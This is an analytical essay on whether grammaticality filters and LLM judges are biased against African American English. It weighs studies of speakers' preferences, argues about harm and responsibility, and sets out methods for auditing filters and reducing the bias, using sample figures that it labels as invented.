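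Studies of whole languages suggest that the direction of a judge's bias can depend on how it evaluates answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges favoured English when they compared answers in two languages, and that low perplexity explained only part of this. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges graded answers with the same content one at a time and gave the highest scores to those in Hindi and Hebrew. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will show the same bias towards AAE in its perplexity scores, its grades for single answers and its choices between pairs.

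Most of the models in the AAE experiments are small or no longer current. The chatbots De Timmerman and colleagues tested date from April 2025. Yang included the newer GPT-5.5, but only to answer reasoning problems, on which the models were less accurate in AAE. Neither of these studies tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model as a judge, nor did Mire and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues or the audit of AAE tweets. Their results may therefore not carry over to the models developers are now most likely to use.

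## Whether removing dialect harms its speakers

A filter can be biased without doing much harm, as when a weather assistant discards one good sentence and shows another. Critics who call dialect filtering whitewashing, meaning that it replaces Black speech with white norms, therefore have to show that someone loses by it. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Filters reject well-formed dialect sentences more often than well-formed standard ones.
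2. The rejected text would have had some value.
3. Its absence makes SAE look like the only correct English, or leaves speakers of the dialect with worse service.
4. The people who build or deploy the filter are answerable for this.

The first premise probably holds for some filters, such as the C4 block list. It is likely but unproven for CoLA classifiers. The other premises concern what follows if the first is true.

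### How small gaps accumulate

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 well-formed sentences, 100 of them in AAE, and runs them through two filters. Each filter passes 90% of the SAE sentences it receives and 70% of the AAE ones.

| Stage | SAE sentences | AAE sentences | AAE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After the first filter | 810 | 70 | 8.0% |
| After the second filter | 729 | 49 | 6.3% |

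Both filters together pass 81% of the SAE and 49% of the AAE. Now suppose the developer trains a generator on the surviving sentences and filters its output in the same way. If each round's output becomes the next round's mix, the AAE share falls to 3.9% after two rounds and 2.4% after three. Each round multiplies the ratio of AAE to SAE sentences by the same factor, so after n rounds

AAE ÷ SAE = (1/9) × (0.49/0.81)ⁿ

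These figures are invented and assume, among other things, that the filters err independently. If both rejected the same good sentences, the second would remove nothing further, and the AAE share would be 8.0% after one round and 5.0% after three. Real filters' errors probably partly overlap, since a CoLA classifier and a perplexity filter may both penalise unfamiliar grammar.

The example also assumes that the developer never adds fresh text and that the generator reproduces its training mix exactly. If half of each new mix came from the original source, the share of AAE in the filtered output would level off at about 4.5%. The decline would be steeper if the generator produced a smaller share of AAE than its training mix contained.

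No study has traced the share of AAE text through real filters in this way, but two have followed dialect through the stages of building a language model. Yang found differences in how models handle AAE and SAE at every stage, from splitting words into pieces to answering questions, and concluded that no single step was responsible. This supports the idea that the gaps accumulate, but it doesn't show that they multiply.

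Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent the same requests in several varieties of English to ten families of open models and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety after each stage of training. A score of 1 means that the replies differ from replies to SAE as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ at all. One model's score for British spelling fell gradually, from 0.171 before chat training to 0.120 and then 0.058. Its score for AAE was only 0.022 before chat training and near zero after the first stage of it. Most of this model's loss of AAE, if it was a loss, had therefore happened before chat training.

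### What speakers lose

The second premise is easy to accept when the rejected sentence said something that no other candidate said. But the system often keeps an SAE sentence with the same content, so only the dialect is lost. In those cases, the premise depends on whether the dialect itself had value.

Some speakers of African American English (AAE) say that removing it harms them. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black American users of writing tools. Each participant also spent three minutes typing gossip as if to a best friend, looked at the corrections Google Docs proposed, and then read ChatGPT's continuation of the story. Several described AAE as their ordinary way of texting friends and family. One said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us", and another said that autocorrect changed her slang until the message made no sense.

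AAE text may also have value as training data that an SAE version can't replace. Training on a document changes a model's weights in a particular direction. Yang compared these directions for reasoning problems in nine models and found that the AAE and SAE versions of the same problem were less similar than two unrelated SAE documents. A developer who deletes an AAE text and keeps its SAE equivalent therefore can't assume that the model will learn the same thing. The measurement doesn't show how much worse the model would become without the AAE text.

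The third premise covers two kinds of harm, which De Timmerman and colleagues call representational and allocational. A representational harm demeans a group or fails to recognise it. An allocational harm deprives people of something material, such as a job or access to a service. AAE speakers already face both kinds of harm outside computing. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research showing that schools routinely assess AAE-speaking children by mainstream norms, and that court reporters transcribe AAE far less accurately than their certification requires.

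The interviews offer some evidence of representational harm. One participant worried that children who use these tools would think "this is the only way that you're supposed to speak". Another said that constant correction makes Black users feel that they don't use proper English. Several hated seeing red lines under names common among Black Americans.

But the lead researcher recruited these 13 people partly through his own social networks, and ten of them had at least a bachelor's degree. They complained mainly about slang and names, and much less about grammar. They were also reacting to corrections they could see, and a filter that runs before the user sees any text can't hurt anyone in that way. It could still teach people that SAE is the only correct English by never showing them anything else, but that is a prediction about years of exposure, which none of these studies tested.

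The evidence that language models serve AAE speakers worse is stronger than the evidence that filters are the cause. The models Yang tested did worse on reasoning problems in AAE. A shortage of AAE in training data could plausibly explain this, and filters plausibly cause some of that shortage. Nobody has yet tested this by training one model with the rejected AAE and another without it, then comparing how well they serve AAE speakers.

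### A product's own voice

A company may reply that it is entitled to choose SAE for its own product, as a newspaper chooses a house style. Many Black Americans agree with that choice, at least in some settings. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in seven situations. The table gives the number who chose each answer.

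| Situation | Always SAE | User chooses | Detect and match | Always AAE | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
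| Text message autocomplete | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

Few respondents wanted AAE all the time, but the three answers that allow AAE together outnumbered "always SAE" in every situation except email. The count was 69 to 30 for a personal assistant and 50 to 43 for a customer service chatbot, though the second difference is too small to be conclusive with a sample of this size. The respondents came from an online research platform, and 81 of them had attended at least some college, so other Black Americans may answer differently.

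People's behavior with an AAE-speaking system can differ from their stated wishes. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers to watch two short videos and answer hard questions about them. A simulated assistant offered help in SAE for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants accepted the SAE assistant's help slightly more often (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations). They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating (about 0.2 for each), and preferred it overall (0.44).

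Some participants who preferred SAE said that the AAE sounded like a joke, and one disliked the idea of AI using it, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Another wrote that the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English", which repeats the stigma that critics of filtering object to. That reason was uncommon, however, and it would be condescending to dismiss everyone else's preference as the result of stigma. The experiment was also partly artificial, because GPT-4 had translated the AAE phrases from SAE and the questions were in SAE.

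In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), AAE speakers tended to give written chatbots lower ratings when the chatbots used AAE, but favoured spoken chatbots with an African American voice and a few AAE features. The written versions used many spellings meant to suggest pronunciation, more than three per turn at the strongest setting, and readers may have disliked these spellings more than the grammar.

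Speakers of other dialects also distinguish between the language they use and the language they want from an AI system. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties, including Irish and Indian English, each compared 100 pairs of texts. One text in each pair had the dialect features expected of a user, and the other had those expected of an assistant. The speakers preferred the assistant version in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the variety, and some commented that the user version was too colloquial for an AI system.

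These studies make it hard to argue that every system should talk like its users. They give less support to a company that defends its filter as a house style, because house styles aren't applied evenly. In five commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested, replies followed British users' spelling modestly, with scores of 0.089 to 0.207, but the score for AAE was at most 0.009. Prestige can't fully explain the gap, since the same chatbots scored 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, which is also stigmatised. Still, a company whose chatbot adapts to some users needs a reason for not adapting to others.

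A filter can also take away the choice of dialect that many of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents wanted. Kou and colleagues found that one model used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text when the user asked for them, and at about 1% otherwise. If a filter trained on SAE checked such a model's candidates before they appeared, it would discard some of the AAE the user had requested, so offering users the choice works only if the filter accepts AAE.

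De Timmerman and colleagues argue that a user option is not enough, because making speakers ask for their own variety puts the burden of fair treatment on people whom these systems already disadvantage. They would prefer models that respond to context without being asked. However, automatic matching was less popular than a user option in every situation that Sandoval and colleagues described except text messages, where the two tied. Automatic matching can also misidentify someone's dialect, and people can easily take that mistake as a guess about their race.

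### Inaccurate and mocking AAE

Another defence of filters is that much machine-made AAE is bad, so that rejecting it protects the people it imitates. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, provide the most detailed evidence. They asked three models for tweets in AAE, counted seven grammatical features, and compared the results with 110,000 tweets by people who were probably using AAE. These are the rates for five of the features, per 10,000 sentences:

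| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Copula absence | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Completive "done" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Each model's mix of dialect features differed from people's in its own way. Llama 3 used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did but almost never used habitual "be", while GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people. The models also tended to attach the features to different subjects. Some of the rates for rare features are doubtful, because a detector that is right 99% of the time can still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, which is more than the number of those sentences that contain habitual "be". The figures for "ain't" are the most reliable, since the detector made no errors on it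 in a manual check.

Dunlap and McCoy also had the models tell life stories as African American interviewees. In these stories, GPT-4o mini used negative concord in 23 sentences per 10,000, compared with 515 in real interviews with AAE speakers. But they specified only the speaker's race, gender and city in the prompt and didn't ask for AAE, so the low rate isn't necessarily a mistake.

The content of the stories was more troubling. The researchers read ten from each model and often found absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as the way out. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history and a wish to help the community. The researchers didn't ask for life stories from narrators of other races, so the study can't show how much of the hardship came from the term "African American" and how much from the way the models write any moving life story.

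Black readers were less critical when the models had real AAE to imitate. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models between two and five authentic examples and had them continue interviews and tweets. They then asked 228 Black Americans to rate whether passages from the models and from people sounded like someone mocking Black speech, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, raters disagreed for nearly all the AAE from both sources. The exception was Llama 3's tweets, which averaged 0.14, compared with −0.79 for tweets by people. However, at least one rater strongly agreed that a passage by the model Mixtral was mocking; it spelled "my" as "mah" and "was" as "wuz".

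The premise of this defence is partly true, since some machine-made AAE is inaccurate or insulting and speakers would be better off without it. But a grammaticality filter is a poor way to remove it, because it checks form and much of the offence is in the content. In one of the stereotyped life stories, Gemma 2 generated "We didn't have much, but we had each other." That sentence would almost certainly pass because it is standard English, while the inoffensive "He don't have no camera" might not. A filter would probably catch some of the exaggerated respelling, but it would not distinguish caricature from the way real people spell.

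A sentence like "He the store go to" is garbled in both AAE and SAE, and a system that stopped filtering to avoid bias would send such text to everyone. This justifies having a filter, but not one that wrongly rejects AAE more often than SAE. A classifier may be unable to tell good AAE from garbled AAE. If so, AAE speakers are harmed at either setting, because a higher threshold rejects more good AAE and a lower one lets through more garbled AAE, which they are the people most likely to read.

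### A user's own words

The case against filtering is stronger when a system edits or continues what a user wrote. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that a preference for SAE matters most in these cases because it replaces the user's voice. Suppose someone writes "He don't have no camera" to a friend and asks for a livelier version. The system generates ten candidates, the filter discards those in AAE, and the user sees three sentences in SAE. The company can't defend this as its house style, because the user will send the message under their own name.

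Yet people sometimes want tools to write in SAE. In the survey by Sandoval and colleagues, 72 of 104 respondents wanted email autocomplete always to use SAE, but only 22 wanted the same for text messages. Both tools complete the user's own words but for different readers, so ownership of the words can't be all that matters. Several writing-tool users interviewed by Basoah and colleagues valued help in sounding professional, and one thought it could help people get past automated screening of job applications. It may well be true, as a critic could answer, that they need this help only because employers penalise AAE, but applicants still have to get jobs while that penalty exists.

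Suggested replies are a mixed case, because the system writes the words and the user sends them. Lucy and colleagues asked people in the United States whether such suggestions should adapt to features of the incoming message. They disagreed more about dialect than about names or writing style, with similar shares answering "never" and "always". The 14 people in the dialect study who said they spoke AAE were 21.6% more likely than the others to answer "sometimes" or "always", but the group is too small to represent AAE speakers in general.

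Those who opposed adapting gave different reasons. Some wanted suggestions to be "grammatically correct", by which they meant standard. Others worried that machine-generated dialect would offend people or suggest words that users would never say. Lucy and colleagues also point out that offering no suggestions for some messages can imply that the senders need the service less. Some participants nevertheless preferred no suggestion to a bad one.

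In these cases, the harm depends on whether the user asked for SAE. Someone who chooses a "professional" setting gets what they want when the system changes "don't have no" to "doesn't have a". But a user who asked only for a livelier sentence loses the dialect they wrote in, and may not realise that the system could have kept it.

### Text for training

A company can train a model on a great deal of AAE and still have it answer in SAE, so screening training data doesn't determine which dialect the model uses in its replies. The house-style defence therefore doesn't justify removing good AAE from training data, and neither do the studies in which AAE speakers preferred a standard-sounding assistant. People who want SAE replies still need the system to understand their questions. One of the writing-tool users objected strongly to ChatGPT's imitation of AAE, comparing it to films from the 1970s,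 but she also said that AI needs to understand what people are saying.

The critics' case is therefore clearest for training data, with two reservations. One is the quality of machine-generated AAE. A model trained on AAE tweets generated by Llama 3 would learn to use "ain't" far too often and habitual "be" almost never, so a developer may have good reason to exclude machine-generated AAE and keep what people wrote. That would require knowing where each text came from, which can't be determined from a grammaticality score.

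The other concerns consent. Some of the interviewees felt protective of AAE and wanted it to stay within their communities. Dunlap and McCoy raise a related worry about models that build on the work of African American artists without credit or payment, and they leave open whether anyone should build systems that imitate AAE at all. Speakers who feel this way don't lose anything when a company leaves their words out of its training data. But a company that filters out AAE as ungrammatical isn't respecting their wishes either, because it hasn't asked speakers what they want. It also removes the writing of people who would have been happy to contribute.

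### Who is answerable

Many people share responsibility for a biased filter. CoLA's compilers collected the labels but didn't propose the corpus as a filter. One developer trained the classifier, another chose the threshold, and a company put the system in front of users. In the invented example, each filter's developer would see a 20-point gap between SAE and AAE, but not the fall in the AAE share to 2.4%.

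This result can also occur without anyone intending it. Kou and colleagues studied the stage of training in which models learn from pairs of better and worse replies. After adjusting for how likely each reply was before this stage, they found that the training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singaporean English in all ten model families. Their software detected dialect in fewer than 1% of prompts in the two training sets they checked. Some participants in the writing-tool interviews suspected that developers had left Black users out on purpose. The participants' experience is good evidence of how the tools work for them, but it can't establish what the developers intended.

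We still hold people responsible for unintended side effects that they could have foreseen and avoided with reasonable effort. In 2018, a developer who downloaded CoLA, which came without any mention of dialect, had some excuse. By 2021 the excuse was weaker, because papers by Batra and colleagues and by Zhu and Bhat had raised the issue. The person who sets a product's threshold has the strongest obligation, because they know whose text the filter will screen and can test it on AAE sentences before release. A company that runs this test, finds a gap and keeps the filter anyway should be able to defend that choice to the people affected.

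## How to test a filter for dialect bias and reduce it

A developer can measure a filter's bias against AAE with a few hundred pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, one in SAE and one in AAE. Running them through the filter takes minutes. Most of the work is getting good sentences and finding people who can judge them.

### Matched sentences and a control

The test should start from sentences that AAE speakers said or wrote, and people who know both varieties should write the SAE versions. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models lost much less accuracy on reasoning problems when rules inserted the AAE features than when people rewrote the problems in AAE. An audit that relied on the *Multi-VALUE* rules of Ziems and colleagues could therefore make a filter look fairer than it is. Both versions should also use ordinary spelling, because a filter might reject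 "wit" for "with" regardless of the grammar.

Speakers of each variety then judge the sentences in that variety, and the developer drops any pair if most judges reject either version. The developer runs the filter on the remaining pairs at the threshold the product uses. Since every remaining sentence is known to be well formed, the share the filter rejects in each dialect is its false rejection rate for that dialect.

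A filter that accepted everything would pass this test with a rate of zero for both dialects, so the audit also needs ungrammatical AAE. Maher (2023), in *Knowledge and Processing of Morphosyntactic Variation in African American Language*, created suitable sentences for experiments on listeners. He took sentences from recorded interviews with AAE speakers and made several versions of each:

| Version | Verb ending | Copula |
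|---|---|---|
| Good in SAE and AAE | They like to play a lot | I'm going crazy right now |
| Good in AAE only | She like to play a lot | He going crazy right now |
| Wrong verb form in both | They likes to play a lot | I going crazy right now |
| Another error in both | Them like to play a lot | He'll going crazy right now |

The wrong verb forms test whether a filter distinguishes AAE grammar from errors or accepts anything that looks non-standard. A filter that accepts them could still be good enough for many products, but one that accepts "He the store go to" would not be. The control should also include garbled sentences from the product's own generator, because Facebook's weather team found that a classifier trained on human errors missed the errors its networks made.

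Here are invented results for an audit with 200 pairs per feature, plus one ungrammatical AAE sentence for each pair:

| Feature | Good SAE rejected | Good AAE rejected | Ungrammatical AAE rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninflected verb | 8 (4%) | 24 (12%) | 150 (75%) |
| Copula absence | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) | 160 (80%) |
| Habitual "be" | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 156 (78%) |
| Negative concord | 8 (4%) | 66 (33%) | 158 (79%) |
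| All 800 pairs | 36 (4.5%) | 200 (25%) | 624 (78%) |

This filter rejects most ungrammatical AAE, but it also rejects grammatical AAE more than five times as often as grammatical SAE. With 200 sentences per feature, the 30% figure for habitual "be" has a margin of error of about six points, so the audit can't show that negative concord fares worse than habitual "be". Both clearly fare worse than uninflected verbs.

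The pairs also help test whether chance explains the difference in rejection rates. Suppose the filter rejects only the AAE version in 174 pairs and only the SAE version in 10. If dialect made no difference, those 184 pairs would split about evenly, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the imbalance.

### Who can judge the sentences

SAE speakers know something about AAE grammar, but not enough to label these sentences. Maher played people short recordings of each variety and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone who spoke that way was to say each written sentence. In a pilot, 21 white Americans who mainly spoke SAE recognised that "They was crying" was much more likely to come from an AAE speaker than from an SAE speaker. They also rated it above "I were crying", which neither grammar allows.

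A larger experiment compared 36 people who spoke SAE and little or no AAE with 27 who regularly used both. The bidialectal group distinguished good AAE from wrong verb forms more sharply. When the SAE group rated AAE speakers' sentences, they rated those that both varieties allow, such as "I was crying", no higher than wrong forms such as "I were crying". An audit that used the SAE group's ratings would have unreliable labels for its controls and for sentences that AAE shares with SAE.

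Speaking AAE does not remove the problem entirely, since even the bidialectal raters thought ungrammatical sentences were more likely to come from AAE speakers than from SAE speakers. Maher suggests that they may have absorbed the belief that AAE lacks rules, or may have been considering people who speak differently from them. One rater commented that older Southerners might drop the verb after "I", though the rater would not. Some of the sentences treated as ungrammatical may also be possible in AAE. The bidialectal group rated strings like "They speaks Spanish" higher than strings like "He were happy", and linguists disagree about whether the "-s" in "They speaks" belongs to the dialect. A developer should leave such disputed strings out of the control.

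These results cover only verb agreement and the copula, and most of the participants were young women recruited through universities. Maher also loosened the definitions of the two groups after his original criteria excluded too many people. But Garcia, Shen and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Bidialectal and monodialectal differences in morphosyntactic processing of AAE and MAE*, that bidialectal speakers accepted AAE verb forms as grammatical more often. By Maher's account, SAE-only listeners in that study showed a brain response associated with grammatical anomalies when they heard sentences such as "The black cat lap the milk", but bidialectal listeners did not.

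The wording of the question matters as well as the choice of judges. Maher told raters to ignore the rules taught in school and used a comprehension question to check that they had understood. His rating scale should not be copied directly. Both groups rated "They was crying" as likelier from an AAE speaker than "I was crying", presumably because it sounds more distinctively AAE. An audit should measure whether a sentence is well formed, so auditors should ask judges whether they, or people they grew up with, could say it.

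Transcripts of AAE speech also need checking, because transcription could remove some dialect features before the audit begins. In another task, Maher's participants typed what they heard in recordings where the next word hid the end of the verb, as in "He sit still". The speaker had not pronounced an "-s", but both groups usually typed the SAE form, "sits".

### Comparing output with input

If an audit finds a gap, one remedy for rewriting tools is a relative filter, which requires only that the output be no worse than the input. TextAttack, a software library for testing whether altered texts can fool a language model, includes one based on CoLA. It splits the original text x and the altered text y into sentences, counts how many of each the classifier labels acceptable, and keeps y if

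n(y) ≥ n(x) − k

where n is the count and k is the loss the developer allows. The developer can also set k as a share of n(x).

Suppose a user asks for a livelier version of "He don't have no camera" and the classifier labels that sentence unacceptable. Then n(x) is 0, so this filter keeps "He ain't got no camera", which an ordinary filter would reject. It also keeps "Camera he the no have", because no count can fall below zero. In a longer text, a rewrite that turned an AAE sentence into SAE and garbled the next one could still pass, because its count could be the same as the original's.

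Comparing probabilities would be more precise. Suppose the original scores 0.30, "He ain't got no camera" scores 0.28 and the garbled version scores 0.05. A filter that allowed a drop of up to 0.05 would keep the good rewrite and discard the garbled one. This works only if the classifier scores good AAE above garbled AAE, which the audit's control can check.

*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) used a relative measure of fluency to evaluate systems that remove toxic wording from Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish text. An output counts as fluent if its perplexity compares well with that of the toxic original. Unchanged copies of the input score 1.00 in all three languages. By contrast, a CoLA classifier accepted only 47% of the unchanged posts in the 2025 detoxification experiment with GPT-4o mini.

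But a relative measure based on perplexity can still score nonsense above human writing. Rewrites by people scored 0.78 for fluency in Russian, 0.67 in Ukrainian and 0.41 in Spanish. The language model LLaMA scored a perfect 1.00 in Spanish, although Dementieva and colleagues describe the content of its output as random. The Spanish dataset was small, with 337 toxic inputs, and none of these comparisons tested dialect.

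Relative filters also do nothing to keep a rewrite in the user's dialect. If someone writes in AAE and the system answers in SAE, the output easily passes. If a user asks for an AAE version of an SAE sentence, the filter may reject it because the classifier scores it as less grammatical than the input.

A relative filter can't help when there is no dialect input to compare against. A weather assistant's input is only a place and a temperature. A counterspeech system replies to a hateful post, but the post's fluency doesn't indicate how the reply should read. When a developer screens web pages for training, each page is the only text available, and comparing it with itself would let every page through.

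### Metrics that tolerate dialect

Some filters and evaluations compare generated text with a reference, usually a human-written version in a standard variety. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023), in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, call a metric dialect-robust if it gives the same score to texts that differ only in dialect. Because small differences are hard to avoid, they also propose a weaker requirement:

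m(y, y′) > m(y, ỹ)

Here m is the metric's similarity score, y and y′ express the same meaning in two dialects, and ỹ closely resembles y but has a different meaning. For example, the metric should score "as recently as April" as more similar to the Indian English "recently only in April" than to "as recently as May".

Five existing metrics passed this test in 46–53% of the English cases, about the rate expected by chance. The range was 35–59% for regional varieties of Portuguese and the same for Mandarin. So the metrics often scored a wrong statement in the familiar dialect higher than a right one in another.

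Sun and colleagues' remedy, NANO, adds a stage of training in which a model sees a sentence with a label such as "English, India" and decides whether the label fits. They then train the model on human ratings of translations as usual. The table gives the share of cases in which their metrics passed:

| Model | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, without NANO | 55% | 57% | 51% |
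| Medium, with NANO | 54% | 65% | 59% |
| Large, without NANO | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| Large, with NANO | 57% | 81% | 74% |

NANO helped the medium-sized model in Portuguese and Mandarin without reducing its agreement with human ratings of translations. Using a larger model helped more but took more compute to run. Neither approach helped much in English, where the test had only hundreds of examples, all in Indian English. NANO would also be hard to extend to AAE because it learns dialects partly from the country codes in web addresses, and AAE has no country code. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

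Their test is more useful to a developer than their remedy. A meaning filter should rate "He don't have no camera" as a closer match to "He doesn't have a camera" than "He has a camera" is, and a filter that cancels the two negatives will fail. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because no one can try every change of meaning. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) adapts the test to spelling by comparing translations that people rated as perfect but that spell words differently. Developers could use a similar set for AAE to measure the effect of respelling separately from that of grammar.

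A robust metric compares meanings, so it can't replace a grammar filter. What Sun and colleagues call a dialect-aware metric would come closer. It takes the name of a dialect and scores the text as an example of that dialect. In their Mandarin test, the medium model with NANO scored both mainland and Taiwanese texts higher under the correct label, while the large model with NANO did so only for mainland texts. They did not build such a metric for AAE.

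### Recognising AAE features

A tagger is a program that marks the grammatical features in a sentence. A developer could use one to find sentences that a CoLA classifier is likely to misjudge, then treat those sentences differently.

Habitual "be" is difficult to tag because most uses of "be" are non-habitual, as in "It would be nice". *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation* (Previlon, Rozet and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on interviews with 517 habitual and 4,012 other uses. Given only the neighbouring words, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.29 for habitual "be". With grammatical information, it reached 0.83. For example, a word like "would" before "be" suggests a non-habitual use, while a pronoun before it and an "-ing" verb after it suggest a habitual one.

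The researchers' best score, 0.95, came after they added artificial sentences to the data, and it probably overstates performance on real speech. The test sets must have included artificial sentences too, because a classifier could not have achieved the reported scores of about 0.95 on both habitual and other sentences if each test set had only 52 of the first kind and 402 of the second.

*Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) compares specialised taggers with two small language models. The specialised tagger for multiple negation, which includes negative concord, is a rule that looks for a second negative word before the next punctuation mark or conjunction. It scored 0.99 on 198 sentences, with one false alarm.

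| Tagger | Multiple negation | Habitual "be" |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tagger | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini, with examples | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), no examples | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), with examples | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The comparison is rough, because the 0.92 again depends on artificial sentences and the F1 scores for the language models average over sentences with and without the feature. Newer models may also do better. In De Timmerman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning found every habitual "be" with no false alarms, though only 12 excerpts contained the construction.

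The negation rule is also less reliable than its score suggests. Porwal and colleagues give "I didn't ask you not to come" as a sentence in which each negative keeps its own meaning. No punctuation or conjunction separates the negatives, so the rule as they describe it would wrongly flag the sentence.

Taggers find dialect features but do not check whether the rest of the sentence is well formed. If a developer exempted every sentence with negative concord from filtering, "Don't camera he no have" would pass along with "He don't have no camera". Features that consist of a missing word or ending are harder to find. An older classifier that De Timmerman and colleagues tested found only 43% of the excerpts with an uninflected verb, even though it was trained on AAE interviews. An exemption could therefore help some AAE sentences and leave others as likely to be filtered out as before.

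Tagging dialect also poses a privacy risk. Porwal and colleagues warn that a tagger could help identify the demographic group of people who use AAE. A company that tags its users' messages to treat them more fairly would create a record from which others could guess their race. Using the tagger only on audit sentences avoids this.

### Lower thresholds, human review and no filter

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. These invented figures continue the audit above:

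| Threshold | Good SAE rejected | Good AAE rejected | Ungrammatical AAE rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 25% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 13% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the gap between the dialects' false rejection rates shrinks from 20.5 points to 4.5, but the filter misses two-thirds of the ungrammatical AAE. The ratio between the two rates grows from under 6 to 10, so a developer who reported only the ratio would conclude that bias had increased. The number of good sentences lost is usually a better guide to harm. A separate, lower threshold for AAE would spare SAE readers the extra errors, but the system would have to identify each text's dialect, and existing dialect labels are often wrong.

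Retraining the classifier on SAE and AAE together could ease this tradeoff if AAE speakers supplied new acceptability labels. Such joint training usually gave the best results in the *VALUE* experiments of Ziems and colleagues. Activation steering changes the generator but not a separate filter.

Human reviewers can decide the doubtful cases, such as sentences that score between 0.1 and 0.5. This is practical for training data or a fixed list of suggested replies, but too slow for a live conversation. Given Maher's results, the reviewers would have to know AAE. They would also need to see a random sample of the sentences with very low scores, because a classifier can be confidently wrong, as one CoLA model was about "We investigated the area for bombs". None of the studies on AAE filtering has measured how much good text this review would recover or what it would cost.

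Whether to keep a filter at all depends largely on how often the generator fails. If g is the share of candidates that are garbled, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false rejection rate, then the garbled share of everything it rejects is

gc ÷ [gc + (1 − g)f]

In the invented audit, the filter rejects 78% of garbled AAE sentences (c) and 25% of good ones (f). If 40% of the AAE candidates are garbled, as might happen with a small network from 2019, about 68% of the rejected sentences are garbled. If only 1% of the candidates are garbled, that share falls to 3%, and the filter discards about 32 good AAE sentences for each garbled one it stops. A product built on a recent model may well be better off without a grammaticality filter, but the case for dropping it is weaker with a poor generator, such as the one in Zhu and Bhat's counterspeech system.

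### Translating AAE before filtering

A developer could also translate every AAE candidate into SAE before filtering. The classifier would then receive "He doesn't have a camera", a kind of sentence it was trained to accept. But if the system shows or stores the translation, "He don't have no camera" is lost, as it would be if the filter had rejected it. The measured false rejection rate might fall to the SAE level while the share of AAE in the output fell to zero. Previlon and colleagues criticise the general approach of removing or neutralising the structure of AAE instead of building systems that can use it.

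Translation can also damage the content. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models converting text between AAE and SAE routinely failed to preserve its meaning and tone. If a translator turned "She BIN married" into "She was married", the result would be fluent but have the wrong meaning, and a grammar filter would keep it.

The developer could instead translate a copy, filter that, and keep the original AAE whenever the copy passes. This preserves the dialect but requires running a translator on every candidate. The filter also judges the translation rather than the original, and a good translator tends to correct errors. It might turn the garbled "He the store go to" into "He goes to the store", which would pass, and the system would then show the user the garbled original.
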